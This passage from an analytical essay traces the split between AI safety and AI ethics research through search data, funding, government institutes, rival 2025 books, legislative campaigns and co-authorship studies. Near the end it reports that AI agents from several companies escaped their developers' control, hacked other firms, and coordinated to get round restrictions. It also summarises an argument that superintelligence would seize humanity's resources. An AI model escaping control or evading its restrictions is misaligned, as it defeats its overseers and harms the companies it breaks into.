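His most elaborate evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. Interest in nearly everything connected with AI rose after ChatGPT, so a simple comparison would make extinction and algorithmic bias appear to help each other. His causal model separates the two influences. In its simplest linear form it is

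Y = bX + cG + u

where Y is interest in some topic in AI ethics, X is interest in extinction from AI, G is interest in AI generally and u is everything else. If b is negative, interest in extinction reduces interest in the topic. The estimate is sound only if nothing outside the model moves X and Y together. A televised hearing about both extinction and bias would be enough to spoil it, and he admitted that the model was not accurate.

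For ten of his fourteen topics, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. It was also associated with fewer searches for copyright, by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in extinction. He discounted this result because people look up copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI. The estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, and its range of uncertainty just excluded zero. This effect is small, but "AI ethics" is much closer than copyright to what worried the critics. The estimate for "algorithmic bias" was positive, but its range just included zero. The searches show little sign of a large displacement, but they can't rule out a small one.

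Prominent critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the warnings as before, with sudden jumps for Bender and Meredith Whittaker. This may be because reporters covering the warnings needed someone to dispute them. If so, the warnings gave AI ethics researchers a larger audience, but partly as opponents of AI safety rather than as experts on discrimination or labour.

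The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of AI ethics, gave larger grants in 2023 than they had previously given the same groups.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

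Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League therefore rose from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement, though the MacArthur grant may have come before the warnings. On 1 November ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. These sums rule out a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics. They are weaker evidence against a slower effect, because foundations take months to decide, and nobody knows what they would have given if the news had not covered extinction.

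American policy in 2023 also seemed to add concern about advanced systems to concern about present harms, rather than replace one with the other. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the risks of advanced systems. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, though introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than passing one.

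The researcher's last comparison was with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that fear of climate collapse distracts from air pollution. He found this less reassuring than it sounds, because rich countries had brought air pollution under some control before they turned to the climate. Most people who care about today's environmental damage also accept the more speculative warnings, whereas many people in AI ethics do not accept the warnings about extinction. He concluded that the argument over distraction was itself rather a distraction, since people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little left to dispute. That is true of individuals, but a government that takes both risks seriously still has to decide what to put on its agenda.

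### The agenda at Bletchley Park

Britain's government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's eight round tables, four of which were about risks. The first three of these covered misuse (including biological and cyber attacks), unpredictable leaps in ability, and loss of control. Only the fourth was about AI's effects on society, such as disrupted elections, crime and inequality.

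The summaries do not match the agenda very neatly. Participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that would escape human oversight. The fourth session, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, was the only one of the four devoted to present harms. Its summary applies the language of the extinction warnings to known systems, which it describes as posing "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

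The best evidence from 2023 that extreme risks were crowding out others is that they took up three of the four sessions at the UK's AI Safety Summit. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* judged that the summit had moved long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, trade unions and civil society groups widely called it a "missed opportunity", partly because speculative risks had taken precedence over harm already happening.

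The government had narrowed the summit's agenda on purpose. The organisers argued that existing international processes and each country's own laws were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. The government also arranged discussions of the subjects it had left out, including one recorded in the British Academy's *Roundtable Possibilities of AI for the public good Summary*. This division is sensible in principle, but a round table at a learned society carries less weight than a summit. Still, nobody had been planning a world summit on algorithmic discrimination for this one to replace. The agenda is good evidence of how ministers ranked the risks, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have paid attention to bias.

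It is also uncertain how much the public warnings contributed to this. They certainly helped make extinction a subject for heads of government. But in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, credited the release of ChatGPT rather than a letter, calling the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She then quoted I. J. Good's remark that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", which was more or less what Mittelstadt and Wachter had warned against.

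The institute she was introducing had a broader remit than the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control. The institute's first evaluations were likely to cover four areas, including harm to society, such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit, agreed before a UK Parliament committee that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. The summit had been criticised for ignoring fairness, but it produced an official body that, at least on paper, counted fairness as part of safety, as Christian's book had counted it as part of alignment.

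### Bias leaves the institute's remit

The UK's AI Safety Institute kept that name for about fifteen months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better described the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

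"Always" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list of priorities. Kyle may have been right about the staff's daily work, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start. If so, the promise to study discrimination never meant much. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted objections from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society.

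The institute kept several present harms in its work, so the change only partly fits the displacement that critics had predicted. Its work was to include fraud and, through a new criminal misuse team, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. People were already suffering from both. The government had separated crime and national security from fairness, rather than future harms from present ones. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the large technology companies, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and pointed to the government institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

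The timing also points to politics more than to the press. The extinction statement was almost two years old by then. A few days before the renaming, the American vice president, JD Vance, had called for less regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, where both the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration on responsible AI (Fortune, 2025). Britain announced the new name together with an agreement to explore uses of Anthropic's AI in public services, and *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) covered both as one story. Kyle gave crime, security and economic growth as his reasons, not American pressure. Still, putting "bias" next to "freedom of speech" makes more sense as a response to complaints about censorship than as a judgement that extinction is more urgent.

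The same complaint was explicit in Washington, where AI safety lost its place. In February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that planned dismissals at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would gut the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported Lutnick as saying that "censorship and regulations" had been passing as national security for far too long. The renamed centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a move towards speed and competition and away from both long-term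 risk and public accountability, which had been the main concerns of the two communities.

If fear of extinction had been drawing governments' attention away from fairness, AI safety should have gained from these changes, or at least kept its name. A government that wanted fewer restrictions on AI had reasons to drop both subjects, whatever newspapers had printed in 2023. The British case gives the critics slightly more support, because loss of control stayed within the institute's remit after discrimination had gone. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle still asked the institute to consider that danger might come "from the models themselves".

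## Empire of AI, The AI Con and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: rival books and shared campaigns

Three books gave general readers incompatible accounts of the danger of AI in 2025, the year Britain and the United States took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, appeared on 13 May, and *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, a week later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, followed on 16 September. The authors disagree about whether AI could threaten human survival, but they all blame the companies that build it.

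### Hype, empire or extinction

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat "AI" as a sales term. Bender had co-written the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Hanna directs research at DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. They write that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality", in a line quoted by Publishers Weekly, and point out that supposedly driverless taxis usually need help from remote drivers. The harm they fear is that employers will replace or downgrade workers because of false promises about what software can do. They want readers to ask what a product automates and who gains from it, to refuse it where they can, and to laugh at inflated claims.

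Bender and Hanna regard AI safety researchers as part of the effort to sell AI. According to a KQED podcast episode, they think boosters, who promise paradise, and "doomers", who predict extinction, are alike because both describe the software as far more powerful than it is. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they say that people worried about humanity's future should be building support for cutting carbon emissions, and complain of "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" instead. Like Gebru's critique of effective altruism, this complaint applies much more to OpenAI's founders than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to outlaw such models.

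In *Empire of AI*, Hao compares the AI industry to a colonial empire, saying it takes data, labour and natural resources from people who have little say and justifies this with a promise of progress. According to Washington Socialist's *The New Colonialism*, she drew on more than 300 interviews with people inside the industry, without OpenAI's cooperation. In Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future*, she traced the comparison to reporting she began for MIT Technology Review in 2019. She blames OpenAI and Sam Altman above all. As an alternative, she describes small systems that communities control, such as a speech recogniser that a Māori broadcaster built for its own language.

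Hao treats the safety community as one of two factions inside OpenAI. Her "Boomers" want to build AGI quickly and her "Doomers" want to build it carefully, but both believe it will transform everything, and that belief helps justify the company's secrecy and demand for resources. Her views are closer to Bender and Hanna's, and she endorsed their book, praising its tools for cutting through "the absurdist narratives that prop up the AI industry".

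The third book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about a different danger. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI models as "grown, not crafted", because engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers. They argue that training favours systems that pursue goals effectively, since such systems score better on many tasks, but that these goals are very unlikely to be the ones the engineers wanted. Like Bostrom, they argue that a system much more capable than people would take the resources people need. It would do so in ways people can't foresee, as a chess program beats a human player with moves the player can't predict. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

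*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is far more confident than Bostrom, who warned in 2014 that many of his points were probably wrong. The third step of its argument depends on that confidence, because it has to show that imprecise goals will be lethal as well as unintended. As a remedy, Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

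Yudkowsky and Soares say little about AI ethics. They use examples of present misbehaviour, such as a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", to show that developers can't simply fix what they have grown. MIRI later used present harms more deliberately. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hoped this would make readers who don't worry about extinction more willing to listen to it on long-term risks. Brian Christian had used bias as an "on-ramp" in much the same way. Researchers who think those harms matter in themselves may dislike this approach.

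Reviewers were divided over *If Anyone Builds It*. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it together with *The AI Con* for *The New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual, while *The Guardian* recommended it. Collier's *More Was Possible*, one of the harsher reviews, appeared in the effective altruist magazine *Asterisk* and found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a needed wake-up call and "a chore to read". Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* also had a mixed review from the legal research site LLRX, whose *Book Review* credited it with identifying real problems, including data centres' energy consumption, but judged that it fell short of objective analysis. Hao's *Empire of AI* had the warmest reception of the three. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* described it as a "jaw-dropping indictment",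 and Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* placed it among the year's best non-fiction.

*If Anyone Builds It* reached seventh place on *The New York Times*'s non-fiction list, according to MIRI (2025). MIRI (2026) later thanked its supporters, saying that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the list. The ranking therefore partly measures how well MIRI organised people who already agreed with it.

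### The campaign to keep state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a clause into a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The clause threatened laws against discrimination by algorithms as well as laws about catastrophic risk, so both communities had reason to oppose it.

*Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (Demand Progress, 2025) announced a letter from more than 140 organisations asking House leaders to remove the measure. The privacy group EPIC (2025), which signed the letter, quoted a sentence that names both "existing threats" such as discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks". That sentence could have appeared in a book by Tegmark or Christian. But the first signers Demand Progress named were unions and employee groups at technology companies. Civil rights organisations also sent their own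 letter, as reported in Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Who objected | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress's coalition, including technology workers, teachers and artists | more than 140 groups |
| By early June | State attorneys general of both parties | 40 |
| 12 June | Civil rights coalition, including the NAACP and Color of Change | more than 50 groups |
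| 19 November | Demand Progress's coalition, against putting the ban in a defence bill | more than 250 groups |

On the safety side, Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the ban in *The New York Times* in June. The two communities opposed the same clause at the same time, but judging by the prominent names involved, they seem to have run parallel campaigns more than a joint one.

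The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, a majority too large to be the work of either research community. People who agree on little else can agree that states should keep the power to pass AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose 10-Year AI Regulation Ban* (2025) describes the attorneys general's objection that the ban would have left consumers unprotected, a concern that doesn't depend on which AI risk matters most. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the conservative Heritage Foundation directly before the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

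The complaint was just as general when the idea returned in the autumn. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) spoke of holding companies accountable if their algorithms harmed anyone, including children. Each signer could apply such broad wording to the harm it cared about.

### Who would sign against superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and described the signers as the broadest group ever to endorse a letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later reported 134,015 signatures.

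The breadth of support for the statement was mostly political. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, shows this range, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also lists Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser. Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, had also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It*, as had Yoshua Bengio. They are the clearest cases of people backing both the book and the statement, but Bengio was already concerned before the book, having signed the extinction warning in 2023.

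In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, an organiser recalls offering the statement to the chief executive of every American company at the frontier. None signed, although Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the extinction statement two years earlier. The organiser argues that two camps could both support the earlier statement: people who think careful developers should build superintelligence first, because competition, weak regulation or China means someone will build it anyway, and people who think nobody should race. This is an opponent's account of why the executives declined, though it fits what their companies were doing.

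Bender has a different reason not to sign the statement. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she maintains that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to come. Someone who believes that has no reason to call for a ban on superintelligence. The statement therefore separated safety campaigners from the safety-minded companies that many of them had once worked with, but left the older boundary between AI safety and AI ethics about where it had been.

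### Bernie Sanders and the alliances of 2026

In March 2026 the institute tried to appeal more widely with its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warned that companies might replace people in ever more roles and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. Much of this matched Hao's own criticism. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, went further than any other politician in combining the two sets of concerns. In late April he held a public forum on AI's "existential threat" with Tegmark, the Canadian researcher David Krueger and two scientists from China. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that he dismissed criticism from the Treasury secretary for inviting them.

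Bender and Hanna (2026), who wrote *The AI Con*, were appalled by the forum and mocked clips of it in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, had admired a press conference Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks before, and couldn't explain the change. Maréchal attributed the growing friendship between progressives and effective altruists to the fallacy that the enemy of one's enemy is a friend, and to the money that effective altruists were spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

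Maréchal's best objection, which Bender and Gebru had made to the pause letter in 2023, was that such language shifts responsibility from companies to software. She applied it to Sanders's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, since nobody talks as if bombs decide whom to kill. The objection doesn't fit Sanders very well, because in the first clip they played he accused "the richest, most powerful people in the world" of building a runaway train. He combined Hao's view of the companies with Yudkowsky's view of the technology.

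By September, Sen. Bernie Sanders was proposing a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and impose up to 20 years in prison for violations, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a similar effort in Britain. Sanders then convened a private briefing for senators of both parties with Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, which *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) had announced. That month he and Bannon appeared at the same conference, according to *MIT professor says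 AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026).

The dispute over state laws also continued. More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and Public Citizen, opposed a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that, according to Demand Progress, would have stopped states from regulating AI. By December Trahan was backing a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) discusses it with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and none is law. Schiff's would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the licensing that critics of Open Philanthropy's fellows feared in 2023.

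### How the books' claims have aged

*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, and its claim that AI is mostly hype has held up poorly. By June 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. That summer, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their systems had escaped their control and hacked into other companies. In May, Bender was still describing AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software so that they take random actions. The actions can't be random, because breaking into a company's network takes a long series of correct ones.

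Some of the claims in *The AI Con* still hold. Companies can exaggerate a technology that works, and an employer can still use it badly. Bender and Hanna are also right that people decided what to connect the agents to. But their argument that extinction warnings are advertising relied on the software being weak, and anyone who accepts that argument now has to explain why the companies would advertise break-ins.

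The same incidents support Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, since OpenAI's engineers evidently didn't get the AI they were trying to train. More than 1,000 of the company's agents found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get round their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The incidents don't show that such systems will acquire lethal goals, and people did find out and respond, as someone who expects gradual trouble would predict. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that these agents were too weak to stop them. That makes their view hard to test, as is Bostrom's treacherous turn, because both are compatible with every failure before the final one.

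Hao's main claims in *Empire of AI* depend less on how capable AI is than those of the other two books. Her criticism of AI companies as empires would still apply if they delivered what they promise, and more capable systems give their owners more power. However, her preference for small, specialised systems has become harder to defend because people would now lose more by giving up the large ones.

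### The missing quadrant

A position between these books already had an audience. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute had published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI could be as important as electricity without being anything like a separate species. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani started a research organisation based on that view. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains the view with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as laws, professions and habits.

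People who take only the power seriously are technological determinists. Many AI executives are in this group, and Kapoor and colleagues remark that some of the industry's strongest critics are too, those who see slowing the technology as the main way to keep society safe. Yudkowsky and Soares fit that description. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption. Much of what Bender and Hanna recommend is close to this. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. If a determinist says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and someone replies that clinical trials take years, Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to speed up trials safely.

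Their evidence is mixed, which suits the position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. They also want more of society's defences to work even when a model misbehaves, and call such resilience the most neglected part of managing AI's risks.

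The proposal could give the two communities common work. Better defences against hacking, or a quick way to appeal against an automated decision, would be worth having whether or not superintelligence is near. But the proposal doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because no institution is resilient to a machine that can defeat all of them, and the disagreement is about whether such a machine is coming. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the speed and scale. Kapoor and colleagues also do some boundary-work in their essay. They are founding an institute, which gives them a reason to describe its field as nearly empty, although they concede that others already work in it.

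### Whom the books moved

The most direct evidence that a legislator used one of the books comes from a hearing where Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up *If Anyone Builds It* and recommended it, adding that "the title tells it all". Sherman had already given a speech about superintelligent machines in 2007, so the book probably did not give him a new opinion. MIRI also said that several members of Congress had told its staff the book affected their thinking, but it did not name them and was asking for donations at the time.

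The evidence about donors is no stronger. In late 2025 MIRI set out to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years. It reported "generous donations" the following June but didn't say what had prompted them. When a reader asked how MIRI knew which of its projects had succeeded, an employee answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk", though it had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Scott Alexander, who had been awarding AI grants, recalls in his *Book Review* that he once asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than better-connected groups, and was told "moral clarity". That may well be why some people give to MIRI, but they could have given for the same reason before the book came out.

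Opinion polls can't isolate the books' effect either. A poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement found that 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and only 5% favoured the fast, unregulated development then under way, according to figures quoted under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). The institute had an interest in the result, and a single poll taken after publication can't show whether opinion changed. The Pew Research Center, which has asked a broader question for longer, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and stood at 50% in June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published. ChatGPT is a likelier cause of that rise than any book. In September 2026 a Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data described that November, found 73% at least somewhat concerned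 that AI could threaten human survival, but its question differs too much from Pew's for the two figures to show a change in opinion.

By then people had many other reasons to worry. That year's newsletters from the Center for AI Safety (2026) covered escaped models, attacks on critical infrastructure and a researcher's resignation. Safety groups were also paying to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described sponsored posts and an eight-week fellowship for online creators, and mentioned a documentary, *The AI Doc*, whose trailer had 5.8 million views. The film opened in March and sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, according to MIRI. MIRI thought the film could alert policymakers, but no legislator seems to have cited it as a reason for acting.

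When legislators gave reasons, they mostly pointed to events and insiders. Sanders's announcement cites the summer's break-ins and the companies' broken promises, and mentions no book. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and current employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. Ted Lieu, who in 2024 had wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent, was promoting a bill to require a "kill switch". In *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, Schiff (2026) tied his urgency to warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

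Coxon's message was close to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with a date added. The book may have made the claim easier to believe, and a year of interviews had certainly made it familiar. But Congress reacted when employees of an AI company made the claim in a few sentences, after largely ignoring Yudkowsky and Soares's book-length version. One senior Democrat was still unpersuaded, telling Solender that people who bring such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI, partly because staff would then not have to learn the subject themselves.

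## What papers and co-authorship show about the separation

Two studies of thousands of research papers both found a wide gap between AI safety and AI ethics. The rival books of 2025 also describe the fields as far apart, but people who write polemical books aren't a fair sample of researchers. The studies have limits too, since several of their headline figures show less than they seem to and neither has data from before 2018.

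### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using the terms in all of that author's papers.

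The safety terms came from surveys organised around the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The measurement therefore follows the boundary that Amodei and colleagues drew in 2016, with "distributional shift" as a safety term and "algorithmic bias" as an ethics term. Some other choices are odd. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, although almost any machine-learning paper might use them. "Explainability" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so a paper on explaining loan decisions could easily count as mixed.

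Roytburg and Miller then linked every two authors who had written a paper together. Excluding people with only one paper in the collection reduced the 20,690 authors to 4,564. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same community, which was 83.1% overall. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

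That can't be quite right, because by their own count 51% of these authors are mixed. The three percentages also fit together in a revealing way. Suppose there are only two groups. If 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay inside safety, then for every link that crosses between the groups there are 0.735/0.265, or 2.77, links inside safety. The same sum for ethics gives 0.682/0.318, or 2.14. Overall homophily is then

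(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831,

which is exactly the published figure. (It is higher than either group's own figure because a crossing link counts against both groups separately but only once in the total.) The same sum reproduces every other row of their homophily table, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the mixed authors formed a third group.

Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the side he or she leaned towards, though they don't describe doing so. The only alternative seems to be that they left the mixed authors out, which wouldn't produce these numbers. No links would then cross between the sides, and homophily would be 100%, because a person whose papers contain only safety terms can't have written a paper with a person whose papers contain only ethics terms. Any term in the joint paper would make one of them mixed.

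If so, the 83.1% means that people who lean towards one subject mostly write with people who lean the same way. This is a real pattern, since random labels for two groups of equal size would put only about half of the links inside a group, and Roytburg and Miller confirmed that shuffling the labels gives much lower homophily. But shuffling authors' labels is too easy a test, because an author's label comes from papers she wrote with her co-authors, so they share part of it automatically. Two people who write everything together will match whatever they write about. A fairer test would be to shuffle the papers' labels, recalculate the authors' labels and measure the remaining homophily. It would also help to compare the figure with that for another pair of specialties. People who work on machine translation probably don't write much with people who work on robot arms, and this isn't considered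 a schism.

The mixed half of the authors may be the more interesting finding, even if loose keywords inflate that share. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) had already argued that people over-emphasise the division between near-term and long-term research, and that this fuels conflict. It separates how capable the AI is from when its effects arrive. For example, someone who studies today's newsfeeds because of what they could do to politics over several decades is hard to place in either community.

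### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the communities is fragile because it depends on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then measured how many of these chains pass through the best-connected authors. In the abstract they attribute more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table behind the claim ranks authors rather than papers. They kept the wording in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

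The real co-authorship network was compared with two artificial ones. The first keeps everyone's co-authors but shuffles the safety and ethics labels, and the second rewires the links at random while keeping each person's number of co-authors the same.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
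| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected people | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The figure is 88.1% in the real network and 86.4% with shuffled labels, so only 1.7 percentage points have anything to do with safety and ethics. A few prolific people connect nearly everyone in this network to nearly everyone else, whatever they work on. The table doesn't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the artificial ones when they remove the best-connected people. The top 5%'s share drops by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

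Their measure of distance has a similar problem. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are, if anything, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. AI ethics may simply be a looser field, since it draws on law, sociology and philosophy as well as computer science. By seven links, the difference between safety–ethics pairs and the average for pairs within a community is no longer statistically significant.

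The divisions within AI safety seem to be mild. Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, chosen by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Universities, companies and non-profits collaborated freely. On a scale where 0 means that institutions pick partners without regard to type and 1 means that they work only with their own type, the score was 0.087. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less with other institutions than the leading universities did.

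Fewer than one in ten authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, yet they made up over 60% of the best-placed quarter of the network. Many had moved between universities and companies mid-career. If the same is true of the people who connect safety with ethics, a few career moves could do more to join the fields than a book urging them to cooperate. The 200-paper study can't test that because it left ethics out. Readers also worried about its hand-picked list of papers. One pointed to perhaps 400 to 500 safety papers from fellowship programmes, many of which were missing from the list.

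### Who argues with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field, which is closer to boundary-work than co-authorship is. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, starting in 2018, and 1,780 AI safety papers from earlier collections and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The safety papers include preprints because much safety research never goes through a conference.

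In the latest version of the study, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four possible combinations:

| Engagement | Integration | Name | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
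|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Low | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

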